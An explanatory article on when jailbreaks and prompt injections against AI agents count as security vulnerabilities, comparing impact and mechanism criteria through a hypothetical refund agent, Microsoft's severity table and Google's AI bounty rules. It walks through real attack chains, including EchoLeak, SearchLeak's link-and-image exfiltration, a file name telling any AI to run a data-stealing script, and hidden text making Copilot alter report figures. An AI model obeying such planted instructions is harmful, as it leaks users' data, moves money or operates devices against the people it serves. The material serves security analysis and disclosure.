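# When Does Jailbreaking an AI Agent Count as a Security Vulnerability? Impact and Mechanism as Criteria

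## The two criteria and the terms they need

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. When chatbots could only write, jailbreaks produced text, such as an insult to a politician or a recipe for napalm. Developers now connect the same kind of model to inboxes, payment systems and command lines, where a jailbreak can move money or leak a password. When a software flaw lets people do such things, companies record it as a security vulnerability, rate its severity, repair it and warn their customers. Security specialists disagree about whether jailbreaks should be handled the same way. Some would decide by what the jailbreak lets an attacker do, others by how it works.

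### Refusals, agents and injected instructions

A language model continues whatever text it receives. Its developer trains it to decline some requests, and a company that builds a product on the model usually adds rules in a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's words. Many products also run filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. Training and system prompts can make a model very likely to refuse a request, but they don't guarantee it, so the same request can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

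A refusal bypass, the plainer name for a jailbreak, exploits this looseness. *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications, lists the common techniques: asking the model to play a character without rules, wrapping the request in fiction, encoding it so that filters miss it, or approaching the forbidden subject in small steps. Defences against these techniques have a poor record. *Prompt injection*, a collection of blog posts by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), describes a test of twelve published defences by researchers who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. Attack success rates for most of the defences had originally been reported as near zero.

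An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let its output cause actions. The developer gives the model a list of functions, such as one that searches an inbox or one that issues a refund. When the model's output names a function and fills in the details, ordinary software runs it and returns the result to the model, which then continues. In a survey of jailbreaks against agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a loop of planning, retrieval, tool use and observation, often with a memory that persists after the conversation ends. The model's refusal may be the only thing that stops an agent from making a payment, whereas in a chat product a refusal only withholds text.

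For the same reason, nobody can tell from an agent's reply alone whether a bypass worked. Mia and colleagues ran nine jailbreak attacks against two models with various defences switched on, and recorded unsafe behaviour in planning, memory and tool use as well as in the final answer. Some defences removed unsafe behaviour from the answer but not from the earlier steps. Both models were small, so the rates may not carry over to the largest systems, but in any agent a tool call can take effect before the model has written its reply.

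People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, which means instructions that a model wrongly obeys. The injection is direct if the user types the instructions and indirect if they arrive in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Indirect injection is possible because the developer's rules, the user's request and the email all reach the model as one stream of text. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. For example, if an attacker emails someone's assistant and asks it to forward the owner's password resets, it may comply.

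Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into its own database command and so lets the visitor write part of the command. In a March 2024 post, he distinguished prompt injection, where an application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt and the untrusted text takes over, from jailbreaking, where someone attacks the model's own safety training. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose risk lists many companies use as a baseline, treats jailbreaking as part of prompt injection. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the model disregards its safety protocols altogether. An earlier edition, *LLM01*, used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection.

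Willison separates prompt injection from jailbreaking because a detector trained on known jailbreaks may catch a plea for a napalm recipe in a grandmother's voice and still miss a polite request to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. How an attack works also has a lot to do with who can fix it. According to OWASP, application developers can reduce prompt injection through system prompts and input handling, whereas preventing jailbreaks takes continuing work on the model's training.

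The categories also overlap, as Willison acknowledges. Many products keep their rules in a system prompt, and a user who talks the model out of such a rule has injected a prompt and bypassed a refusal with the same words. Mia and colleagues handle the overlap by separating an attack's route from its objective. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy, so an injection that only diverts the agent from one permitted task to another does not qualify.

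### What security people mean by a vulnerability

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors deal with newly found flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*). A security policy is the set of rules on who may do what in a system. The CVE Program, which runs the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a weakness whose exploitation harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is harmed when people read what they have no right to read, integrity when they change data or trigger actions without authority, and availability when they stop a system from working.

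The definitions usually identify the same flaws, but not always. An intruder who violates a security policy without damaging anything has exposed a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition, but may not have under the CVE Program's. CERT/CC has since had to consider whether a model's refusal rule counts as a security policy.

Neither definition requires a programming error. CERT/CC's list of causes includes software defects, design decisions, configuration and unexpected interactions between systems. The CVE Program has also left most of the judgement to the bodies that assign CVE numbers. Under the 2020 rules that Spring and colleagues quote, if a product's owner considered an issue a vulnerability, everyone else had to treat it as one. An issue that violated the product's security policy "should" count, and one that only had a negative impact "may" count.

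The rest of the vocabulary describes what happens once somebody has found a flaw.

- **CVE** stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. A CVE is a numbered public record of one known vulnerability, issued by an organisation that the CVE Program has authorised, and often that organisation is the vendor itself.
- **CVSS**, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the technical severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10.
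- **An advisory** is the vendor's public notice. It names the vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy.
- **A bug bounty** is a reward that a vendor pays to outsiders who report flaws. Each vendor decides which findings qualify, and the large AI companies have decided differently.
- **Coordinated disclosure** is the usual sequence for a report: the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor gets time to prepare a fix, and publication follows.

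CVE numbers matter in practice. Scanning tools look for products with numbered flaws, and Spring and colleagues point out that when US government rules require agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, officials usually take "known" to mean listed in a national database that accepts only flaws with a CVE number. But many real vulnerabilities never get a number, a common example being wrongly set file permissions on a particular server, so a flaw without one can still be a vulnerability.

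Attacks that work by instructing a model already appear in the catalogue. Promptfoo describes one in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Injected text got the assistant to turn on a setting that approved its own commands, and it could then run code on the user's machine. That flaw, CVE-2025-53773, scored 7.8, and Microsoft patched it in August 2025. A flaw in the code editor Cursor, CVE-2025-54132, scored 4.4. It let an attacker leak data by having the editor load a remote image inside a diagram. Both cases are easy to classify because the vendor had something concrete to change. A refusal bypass is harder to classify when only the model failed.

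### Impact and mechanism

Under the impact criterion, a refusal bypass is a vulnerability if it lets an attacker cause a security harm, however the bypass works. Security harm means the damage in the CVE Program's definition, and the attacker must be able to cause it in the system as deployed. A content jailbreak, whose only result is text or images shown to the person who made it, does not meet this criterion. Willison calls the most common kind a "screenshot attack", since the usual damage is embarrassment for the vendor. Dangerous instructions are harder to classify because they could help someone commit a serious crime, but the harm would come later, through that person's own acts, and would leave the AI system and its users' data untouched.

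The mechanism criterion classifies a bypass by how it works. This alone settles little, because people still have to agree on which mechanisms count, and they argue for two opposite positions.

CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability covers design decisions as well as defects, and letting a persuadable component control a payment is a design decision. One argument that jailbreaks cannot be vulnerabilities relies on a narrower definition. It holds that a jailbreak only persuades a model. Nobody has corrupted memory or skipped a password check, and the software has responded to text as it always does, so there is no faulty line to patch. On this view the bypass is a safety flaw for the people who train the model to deal with. The argument has some weight because defences have a record of failing, and a vendor that opened a case for every phrasing that worked would never finish closing them.

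The other version draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, that a jailbreak is a vulnerability whatever follows because it defeats a safeguard. Security teams take a broken login page seriously before anything is stolen, and a vendor that advertises a refusal as protection invites people to rely on it. But a login page protects an account, while a refusal may protect an account or only prevent a tasteless joke. If defeating a safeguard is enough to make a jailbreak a vulnerability, both cases are treated alike.

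### The refund agent

An example shows where the criteria agree and where they differ. An online shop runs a support agent that can issue refunds of up to $200. The shop's instructions tell it to refuse refunds more than 30 days after purchase. A customer who bought something for $180 forty-five days ago falsely claims that a manager has approved an exception, and keeps pressing until the model agrees. Four versions of the system receive this same persuasion. In the last, the agent reads it in one customer's message while helping another.

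| Version | What happens | Impact criterion | Mechanism: "it only persuades a model" | Mechanism: "it defeats a safeguard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Chat model without tools | The model writes that it has approved the refund. No money moves. | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability | Vulnerability |
| (b) Agent, no check on the server | The agent issues the refund and the shop loses $180. | Vulnerability | Not a vulnerability | Vulnerability |
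| (c) Agent, server checks the purchase date | The agent requests the refund and the server blocks it. | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability | Vulnerability |
| (d) Persuasion planted in another customer's message, no check on the server | The agent refunds the sender's expired order during someone else's conversation. | Vulnerability | Not a vulnerability if only code defects count; a vulnerability if obeying an outsider's text counts | Vulnerability |

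The mechanism verdicts are the same in (a) through (c) because the customer's words and the model's failure are the same. Only the impact verdict changes, because the software around the model changes.

In (a), an unhappy customer has a promise that the shop never meant to make. The shop could lose money if a member of staff decides to honour it, but the chat model gave the customer no power over the shop's money.

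In (b), the customer triggered a payment that the shop's rules forbid, which is a loss of integrity. The $200 limit caps each refund but not the total, since anyone with an expired order can copy the wording. The shop's system also has an ordinary flaw that has little to do with persuasion, because the refund function pays whenever the model calls it, without checking the date. OWASP advises keeping such functions in code and giving the model only the access its job requires. Its 2026 list includes this kind of flaw under the name excessive agency. Respan (2026), a guide from another seller of testing tools, describes that entry as covering damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave. Someone who cares only about mechanism could therefore accept that (b) contains a vulnerability and still deny that the jailbreak is the vulnerability. The difference affects the repair, because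 the shop can add a date check to its own server, whereas the company that trained the model can only make the persuasion less likely to work.

Version (c) is the hardest case for the impact criterion. The model failed exactly as before, and a report of the failure would still be useful to the shop, because it would show that only the date check now protects the shop's money. If the shop later lets the agent hand out store credit and forgets to add a check there, the old wording may work again. A verdict based on impact therefore applies to one deployment at one time, and it can change even if the model doesn't. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the damage. The date check is as good as a fix for the shop's refund rule but at most a mitigation for the model.

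Version (d) has the same impact as (b), and the server check from (c) would also stop it. In (b) the agent obeyed the customer, who was at least the person it was there to serve, whereas in (d) it followed instructions in text that it should have treated as information. People who are unconcerned about persuasion tend to take this more seriously. Promptfoo, for example, classifies attacks through hidden content as breaking trust boundaries in the application, and jailbreaks as breaking safety rules in the model. It does not apply this distinction consistently, though. In its guide, Promptfoo places jailbreaks within the model's text generation but elsewhere warns that a jailbreak of an agent with system privileges can become a compromise of the system, which is what happened in (b). Willison's test does not separate the two versions either, because in both the application has joined untrusted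 words to the shop's own instructions.

A small change to (d) is also a problem for the safeguard argument. Suppose the planted message asks the agent to cancel and refund an order that a different shopper placed ten days ago and still wants. The refund is within 30 days and under $200, so the agent breaks no refusal rule and no safeguard fails. Mia and colleagues would not count the attack as a jailbreak. But a stranger has still cancelled someone else's order, which is a vulnerability under the impact criterion for the same reason as before.

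## Microsoft: severity set by harm to other users

Microsoft has built AI assistants called Copilot into Windows, the Edge browser, Outlook, Word and its programming tools. When someone reports a flaw in one of them, the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) compares the report with a published "bug bar", which lists types of flaw and the severity of each. For attacks that work by instructing a model, the bug bar is close to the impact criterion, because the rating depends on what the attacker gains. But Microsoft also normally requires that the harm reach someone other than the attacker. A public dispute in January 2026 was largely about this requirement.

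### The severity table

Microsoft's current version, *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, defines prompt injection as the ability to inject instructions that make a model generate unintended output "resulting in a specific security impact". That impact determines the severity rating.

| What the attacker can do | What the victim has to do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
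| Extract another user's data, or take privileged actions on another user's behalf | Nothing ("zero click") | Critical |
| Extract another user's data, or take privileged actions on another user's behalf | Click at least once | Important |
| Only influence or manipulate the model's output | Not specified | None; Microsoft assesses content issues separately |

A privileged action is one the attacker has no right to take, such as sending mail from the victim's account. MSRC treats the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

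The same ratings apply to input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input, such as an image, so that the model misreads it. Although this attack contains no instructions, it is also Critical if it leaks another user's data without requiring a click. A classification based on mechanism would separate the two attacks.

Elsewhere in the document, Microsoft also counts harm to itself. It rates copying a model as Critical if the model's design or weights (the numbers it learns in training) are highly confidential. It rates getting a model to reveal another user's confidential input as Important. Microsoft does not consider extracting a service's system prompt a vulnerability, whatever method the attacker uses.

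Most content jailbreaks fall under a separate heading, content-related issues, which has eleven categories ranging from profanity to chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft decides whether such an issue is in scope for investigation, but does not rate it on the severity scale that runs up to Critical. Some categories depend on what the attacker could have found elsewhere. Weapons content counts if it contains information not readily available to the public, and "malicious uses" covers output that greatly reduces the effort or expertise needed to do harm.

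### What the 2023 version counted

Microsoft first extended its bug bar to AI in August 2023. The announcement, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, used the term "command injection" for instructions that make a model deviate from its intended behaviour. Microsoft preferred this term to "prompt injection" because inserting text into a prompt is harmless on its own. An instruction to do a completely different task counted as command injection, but irrelevant text did not. The instruction could also be contained in a specially made image.

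The 2023 definition was thus based on mechanism, and Microsoft then used impact to decide scope and severity. If only the attacker saw the manipulated response, Microsoft considered the flaw out of scope and asked researchers to report it through the product's feedback channel, as they would any non-security bug. It rated a flaw as more severe if other users saw the manipulated response or if the response was used in decisions affecting them.

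In the current table, impact is part of the definition. For example, an outsider might hide text in a document that makes Copilot give an employee the wrong meeting time when summarising it. The 2023 wording treats this as a command injection whose result another user sees, which makes it a vulnerability with a raised severity. Under the current wording, it looks like manipulated output, which has no severity. The current version is narrower here, although both address harm to others.

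Microsoft also reversed its position on system prompts. In 2023 it listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, with severity depending on how confidential the prompt was. The classification of system prompts still appears in one column heading of the current table, apparently left over from that approach. The overall change may be smaller than it looks, since Microsoft said the definitions in the announcement were for reference only and treated the classification document as authoritative.

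The criteria have since stayed the same while the number of reported flaws has grown. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that it was not changing its bug bar for now and that severity remained "grounded in real-world impact and exploitability".

### EchoLeak and SearchLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, can read a company's emails, Teams chats and stored files. In January 2025 the research group Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a way to steal that data by email. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The attacker gets instructions into the system, and the model looks up private data and writes it into the address of a link. In the ordinary variant the data reaches the attacker's server when somebody clicks the link, but EchoLeak needed no click.

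According to Information Security Buzz, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the public record, CVE-2025-32711, which was published on 11 June with a CVSS score of 9.3. Microsoft described the flaw as "AI command injection", a name it had introduced in 2023, and rated it Critical. That is the highest rating in the table, and it applies here to the table's clearest case, in which a stranger reads someone's data without the victim doing anything.

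SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis found in Copilot's enterprise search, needed one click. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a chain of three flaws, one specific to AI and two long familiar from web security. CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain Turns the AI Assistant Into a Data Theft Partner* explains how they fit together:

1. The attacker sends the victim a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot reads whatever follows the letter "q" in that link as a request from the user, so the attacker can write the request.
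2. The request sends Copilot through the victim's emails, files and calendar for something valuable, such as a login code, and has it include an image tag in its response.
3. Copilot normally wraps its output so that the browser shows such tags as harmless text. But the browser loaded the image while Copilot was still "thinking", before the wrapping took effect. Programmers call this a race condition.
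4. The browser may load images only from approved addresses, and Bing's image search is one of them. The tag therefore pointed to Bing, whose servers then fetched the attacker's address and carried the stolen data with the request.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-42824, appeared on 4 June 2026, eleven days before Varonis published its account. Microsoft again described the flaw as command injection, although an engineer could have broken the attack chain at the race condition or at Bing without changing the model.

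The AI table was a better guide to whether Microsoft would accept the SearchLeak report than to how severely Microsoft would rate it. The table classes a one-click theft as Important, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft marked SearchLeak Critical. Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The CVSS formula produces these scores for a complete loss of confidentiality with and without user interaction, respectively, so the two bodies may have disagreed about whether opening a link counts as interaction. The Critical rating may have a similar explanation. On its general severity scale, Microsoft rates flaws by their worst theoretical outcome and accepts browsing to a web page as part of an attack "without user interaction". But that passage concerns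 attacks that run code, which SearchLeak did not do.

In both cases the damaging step was something Copilot is supposed to do, searching a mailbox on request, but the request came from the wrong person. Microsoft has accepted other reports of this kind. Reprompt, described in Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026), used the same part of a link to hijack a victim's session in the personal version of Copilot. Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. On 5 December, Fadilpašić (2026) reported three more attack methods, collectively named ReLeak, in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

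### John Russell's four reports

In the month that Microsoft fixed Reprompt, the security engineer John Russell said publicly that the company had rejected four of his reports on Copilot. According to a summary on the blog of TecnetOne, a security company, Russell had used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose the system prompt. He had bypassed Copilot's file-type limits by encoding a forbidden file as plain text (in base64), pasting it in and having it rebuilt inside the session. He had also run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. HackingPassion, a security blog, reports that Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

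Microsoft reasoned that the behaviour crossed no security boundary, affected only the user's own session, and gave nobody unauthorised access to data or extra privileges. The bug bar supports Microsoft's position most clearly on the system prompt, which it explicitly excludes.

The commands resemble version (c) of the refund agent, where the model made a forbidden request and the server blocked it. Copilot ran Russell's commands, but the isolated environment apparently contained them. The report would have been more serious if a command had escaped that environment or reached another customer's files. The file-type bypass is harder to judge because its seriousness depends on the limit's purpose. If the limit only kept out formats that Copilot handles badly, bypassing it is a nuisance. If Microsoft relied on it to keep dangerous files away from a fragile program, the bypass removed a protection,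 though Russell would still have had to show what harm could follow.

Security specialists disagreed. Some said Russell had found a known limitation of language models, which cannot reliably tell instructions from data, and that no vendor could remove it without making the product much less useful. Russell answered that Claude, Anthropic's model, had refused the same inputs, so the problem was how Microsoft checked them.

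His comparison is good evidence that Microsoft could have done better. It does not show that anyone was at risk, because a competitor can also block something harmless, or whether the difference came from the model or the software around it. HackingPassion notes that Microsoft made Claude models available by default in Copilot for most business customers on 7 January 2026. Tenable reported that a different injection had already worked on a Claude model inside a Microsoft product.

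OWASP's position on system prompts lies between the two but is closer to Microsoft's. TecnetOne reports that OWASP does not consider exposure of a system prompt a vulnerability in itself, because the danger comes from what the prompt contains or controls. Leaking a prompt that contains a password is serious. Leaking a prompt that is the only barrier to a privileged action is also serious, though the exposure matters less than the decision to rely on a prompt. OWASP adds that an attacker can often infer the rules by talking to the model, without reading the prompt.

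A later case gives Russell's side some support. Varonis found another chain of flaws, CoSnitch, partly by asking Copilot questions about itself until its answers showed how someone could abuse it. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft patched the chain as CVE-2026-24301, with a score of 8.8. A model's disclosures about its own workings can therefore help an attacker even if they harm nobody directly. Microsoft can reply that it acted once the researchers had a complete attack, which the bug bar requires them to show. The drawback of this approach is that small findings go unrecorded until someone combines them.

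### Tenable's file name

The second rejection is more awkward for Microsoft. In 2025 the security company Tenable tested Copilot Chat, an assistant inside the code editor Visual Studio Code, in a mode that lets it run commands. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a project folder containing a text file whose name is a one-sentence request for any AI assistant that reads it to open the file and follow the instructions inside. Those instructions are to run a setup script, which reads a file on the user's computer and sends the contents to an outside website.

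The attack works because Copilot Chat adds the names of the files in the folder to the user's prompt. The user only has to open the folder and type something, even "hello". Tenable demonstrated the attack with Claude Sonnet 4. It did not succeed every time, and some steps needed the user's approval. Tenable argued that people approve actions quickly when an agent proposes many of them, and that running a setup script looks normal in a programming project. Tenable also tried a version without the script, in which the assistant sent the data itself, which needed fewer planted files but more approvals.

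Tenable first contacted GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes the product, in July 2025 and submitted the report to MSRC on 6 August. On 3 October Microsoft replied that the behaviour was not a security vulnerability because it matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, an editor feature that asks users whether they trust whoever created a folder and restricts what can run if they say no. Tenable reproduced the attack again on 20 October, and Microsoft said two days later that it was passing the information to its engineers. According to Tenable's notice, no fix will follow.

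In CVE-2025-53773, the GitHub Copilot flaw that Microsoft did patch, the injected text turned on automatic approval, so the user could no longer refuse. Tenable's attack left the approval step in place, though people might use it carelessly. Copilot's agent was also one of the products in Comment and Control, an April 2026 disclosure that earned the researchers bounties but no CVE.

### Does "another user" measure impact?

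Microsoft's test and the impact criterion agree on content jailbreaks, which fail both. Google also excludes jailbreaks from its rewards. The two tests differ on version (b) of the refund agent example, the forbidden refund. The shop loses $180, but the customer reads nobody else's data and acts only in his own name, so neither of Microsoft's rated descriptions of prompt injection fits. The planted message that cancels another shopper's order easily meets Microsoft's test.

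Microsoft could still cover version (b) in another way. Its older categories, such as tampering, continued to apply to AI systems after 2023, and it reserves the right to classify anything the current document leaves out. But a company that copied only the prompt-injection ratings for its own agent would have to add itself to the list of possible victims.

In Tenable's case, the victim was clearly another user. An outsider could publish the folder, someone else would download it, and after some interaction a file would leave that person's computer. Read literally, the current table rates this Important. Microsoft rejected the report because the user had chosen to trust the folder, so it decided where the boundary lay before it considered the damage.

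Manipulated output is a further difficulty because it can harm someone other than the attacker without leaking anything. The Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word document, in small white text on a white background. When Copilot used the document as source material for a new report, it halved the financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into the report, which could then infect others. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Måløy reported the attack on 6 March 2026. In April Microsoft shipped a new editing feature that blocked his original wording, but a reworded prompt worked, and MSRC opened a second case. Microsoft changed the underlying model on 14 July, but Måløy had a working attack again by the next day.

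Wrong figures in a colleague's report are a loss of integrity by any ordinary definition. But they also fit the description "influence or manipulate the generated output", and the current table lists no severity for that. The 2023 announcement handled this better because it distinguished output that only the attacker sees from output that reaches other people.

In practice Microsoft has been less strict than its table. It worked on Måløy's attack for months and issued a CVE for another of his findings. In that one, hidden instructions in outside emails made Copilot in Outlook misstate meeting times, put internal material into replies to the attacker, or report a nonexistent cyberattack. Microsoft's *Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026) rates the flaw, CVE-2026-55145, as Moderate, which is not one of the table's ratings for prompt injection. Since one of the three effects leaked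 data, the case does not prove that Microsoft would issue a CVE for a false meeting time alone.

Judgements about boundaries also affect the numerical scores. In CVSS, the scope entry records whether the damage extends beyond the security authority of the flawed component. EchoLeak's scope was "changed". Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) lists a related flaw, CVE-2026-26133, in which hidden instructions in files or emails steered Copilot's summaries. Its score of 7.1 comes from the same entries as EchoLeak's 9.3, except that it needs user interaction and its scope is "unchanged". EchoLeak would have scored 8.2 with its scope unchanged, so half of the gap between the two flaws comes from user interaction and half from a decision about whether the attack crossed a boundary.

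Microsoft's best reply is that measuring a security impact requires choosing a boundary first, since the CVE Program's categories of confidentiality and integrity depend on rules about who may do what. The line between one user's account and another's is a sensible first boundary because customers understand it and software can enforce it whatever the model does. Aim Labs argued similarly about EchoLeak. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes its researchers as saying that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Russell's reports fail by that standard because he already had every right that his session gave him.

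The reply works less well for Tenable's report, because the boundary depended on what the user had agreed to. Someone who trusts a project's authors has arguably accepted the risk of running their scripts, which could steal files without an AI's help. It is less clear that they have also agreed to let the assistant follow instructions in a file's name. Microsoft can defend its rejection by pointing to the trust prompt and the approvals that followed, but the severity table includes only the number of clicks, not what the user thought they were for.

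## Google: rewards for rogue actions, none for jailbreaks

Google pays outsiders who report security flaws through its bug bounties, called Vulnerability Reward Programs (VRPs). Since 2023 it has offered rewards for prompt injections that change another person's account, but not for jailbreaks. Google mostly bases this distinction on impact. But several of its stated reasons for excluding jailbreaks concern how they work, and those reasons would also exclude injections that Google pays for.

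A company can fix a flaw without paying for the report, so what earns a bounty is a narrower question than what counts as a vulnerability. Google offers no rewards for jailbreaks, but says it constantly works on defences against them.

### The 2023 criteria

Google (2023) published its first reward criteria for AI products on 26 October 2023. It added them to its Abuse VRP, which covers product features that people can misuse. Google listed four scenarios under the heading "prompt attacks".

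| Scenario | In scope? |
|---|---|
| An injection that the victim cannot see changes the state of the victim's account or assets | Yes |
| An injection affects a tool whose response feeds into decisions that directly affect victims | Yes |
| A user extracts the system prompt | Only if it contains sensitive information |
| A user gets the product to generate forbidden, misleading or false content in their own session, for example by a jailbreak | No |

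The last entry covers only jailbreaks that produce content in the user's own session. It would not cover a jailbreak that got an agent to delete a stranger's files, but a researcher could report that under a general provision for any behaviour that clearly qualifies as a security or abuse issue.

Google applied a similar test to attacks on the model itself. It counted a planted hidden trigger or tampered training data as in scope only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. Google also excluded harmful uses that other tools already allow, such as getting an answer to a dangerous question when the answer is online. This is also a test of impact, because it depends on whether the attack lets someone do something they couldn't do before.

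Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set rewards from $100 to $13,337 using a grid of impact and probability. Impact covered harm to users, such as privacy violations and financial loss, and the number of people at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as access to the victim's device, and on how likely the victim was to notice.

In the first year of its AI bug bounties, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000 (Brown and Jaycox, 2024, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). About one report in six led a product team to make a change, which is close to the rate across Google's bounties. Google (2025) described a live hacking event at which it received 35 reports and paid over $87,000. One rewarded finding was titled "Hacking Google Bard - From Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration"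 (Bard was the earlier name of Google's chatbot Gemini).

### The AI Vulnerability Reward Program

On 6 October 2025 Google moved these rules into a separate AI VRP. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) said a single set of rules and reward tables would make the scope clearer. By then Google had paid over $430,000 for AI-related reports.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, an issue belongs in the new program if interaction with a language model or another generative system is an integral part of the issue. The mechanism therefore determines which program handles a report. The reward depends mainly on what the attacker achieves and in which product.

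The program has eight categories. The descriptions below draw on SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and most of the reward amounts come from a summary by Particle News.

| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks a victim's sensitive information without the victim's approval | $15,000 |
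| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code on a Google site, where it can convincingly deceive other users | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Copies the parameters of a confidential model | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Lastingly manipulates a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Gets data out past an access restriction | Under $5,000 |
| Unauthorised usage | Turns on server-side features without permission | Under $5,000 |
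| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops the product from working for someone else | Under $5,000 |

Google pays the most for reports on its flagship products, which include Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail and Calendar. A rogue action in a standard product, such as the coding agent Jules, earns up to $15,000. Data exfiltration earns up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products, and up to $10,000 in a third tier for Google's other AI integrations. Bonuses for a report's quality and novelty can raise the top payment to $30,000. The amounts are at best a rough guide to severity, because the same attack can earn less in a product that Google considers less important.

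Model theft and unauthorised usage, two of the categories, can harm Google without harming any other user. Google's list therefore comes closer than Microsoft's prompt-injection ratings to covering version (b) of the refund agent, where the shop itself lost the money. The unauthorised usage category appears to cover a user who talks an agent into switching on a paid feature in their own session, at Google's expense.

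The AI VRP had paid out $350,000 by the time of Google's review of 2025, bringing the total for AI flaws to $890,000, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*. A large part of that total came from a hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, where more than 70 reports earned over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

Google also added AI features to its separate Chrome bounty. VPN Central's *Google bug bounty payouts hit record $17 million in 2025* reports that a serious breach of a security boundary through Chrome's agent features can earn up to $20,000. Later in 2026, Google reduced many ordinary Chrome rewards. It also ended some Chrome bonuses, which SecurityWeek links to a surge in AI-driven submissions. From 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software.

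### Which prompt injections qualify

News reports of the October 2025 launch differed on whether the program covered prompt injection. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* listed prompt injections among the flaws covered.

Google's rules and examples show that some prompt injections qualify for rewards. The 2023 criteria expressly included injections that alter a victim's account, and heise's *Google* reports the same provision in the new program's list of qualifying bugs. OODAloop gives two of Google's examples, which illustrate the two best-paid categories. In one, an indirect prompt injection causes Google Home, the company's smart-home system, to unlock a door. In the other, an injection makes the model summarise someone's email and send the summary to the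 attacker.

The confusion probably comes from how Google explained the exclusion. SecurityWeek quotes Google saying that a VRP is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". An injection that only changes what the model writes is a content-related issue, but one that unlocks a door has effects beyond the text. SecurityWeek's list of qualifying attacks includes changes to a victim's account and leaks of sensitive information, and prompt injection is an obvious way to cause either through a language model.

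Google's published criteria depend more on whether an attack has a victim than on whether the injection is direct or indirect. Saying that Google excludes direct injections and pays for indirect ones works as a rule of thumb, since people who type instructions into their own session usually have no victim. But if a job applicant chatting with a recruiting assistant persuades it to delete a rival's application, that direct injection fits the description of a rogue action because it changes someone else's data. A web page that makes Gemini swear while summarising it is an indirect injection, but it would earn no reward.

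0DIN, another bounty program for AI flaws, gives more weight to how an attack reaches the agent. It grades attacks on agents partly by impact and partly by how much the victim has to do, and it pays nothing if the victim has to paste a prompt into their own agent.

### The poisoned calendar invitation

The attack that best illustrates a rogue action used a Google Calendar event to operate the devices in someone's home. Researchers had demonstrated it before the new program began, and both heise and OODAloop use it to explain the category. It is an indirect injection with three steps:

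1. The attacker puts instructions for an AI model into a calendar event and gets the event into the victim's calendar, for example by sending an invitation.
2. The victim asks Gemini about their schedule, and Gemini reads the event.
3. The model follows the instructions and calls a smart-home tool, and ordinary software then opens the shutters or switches the lights on or off.

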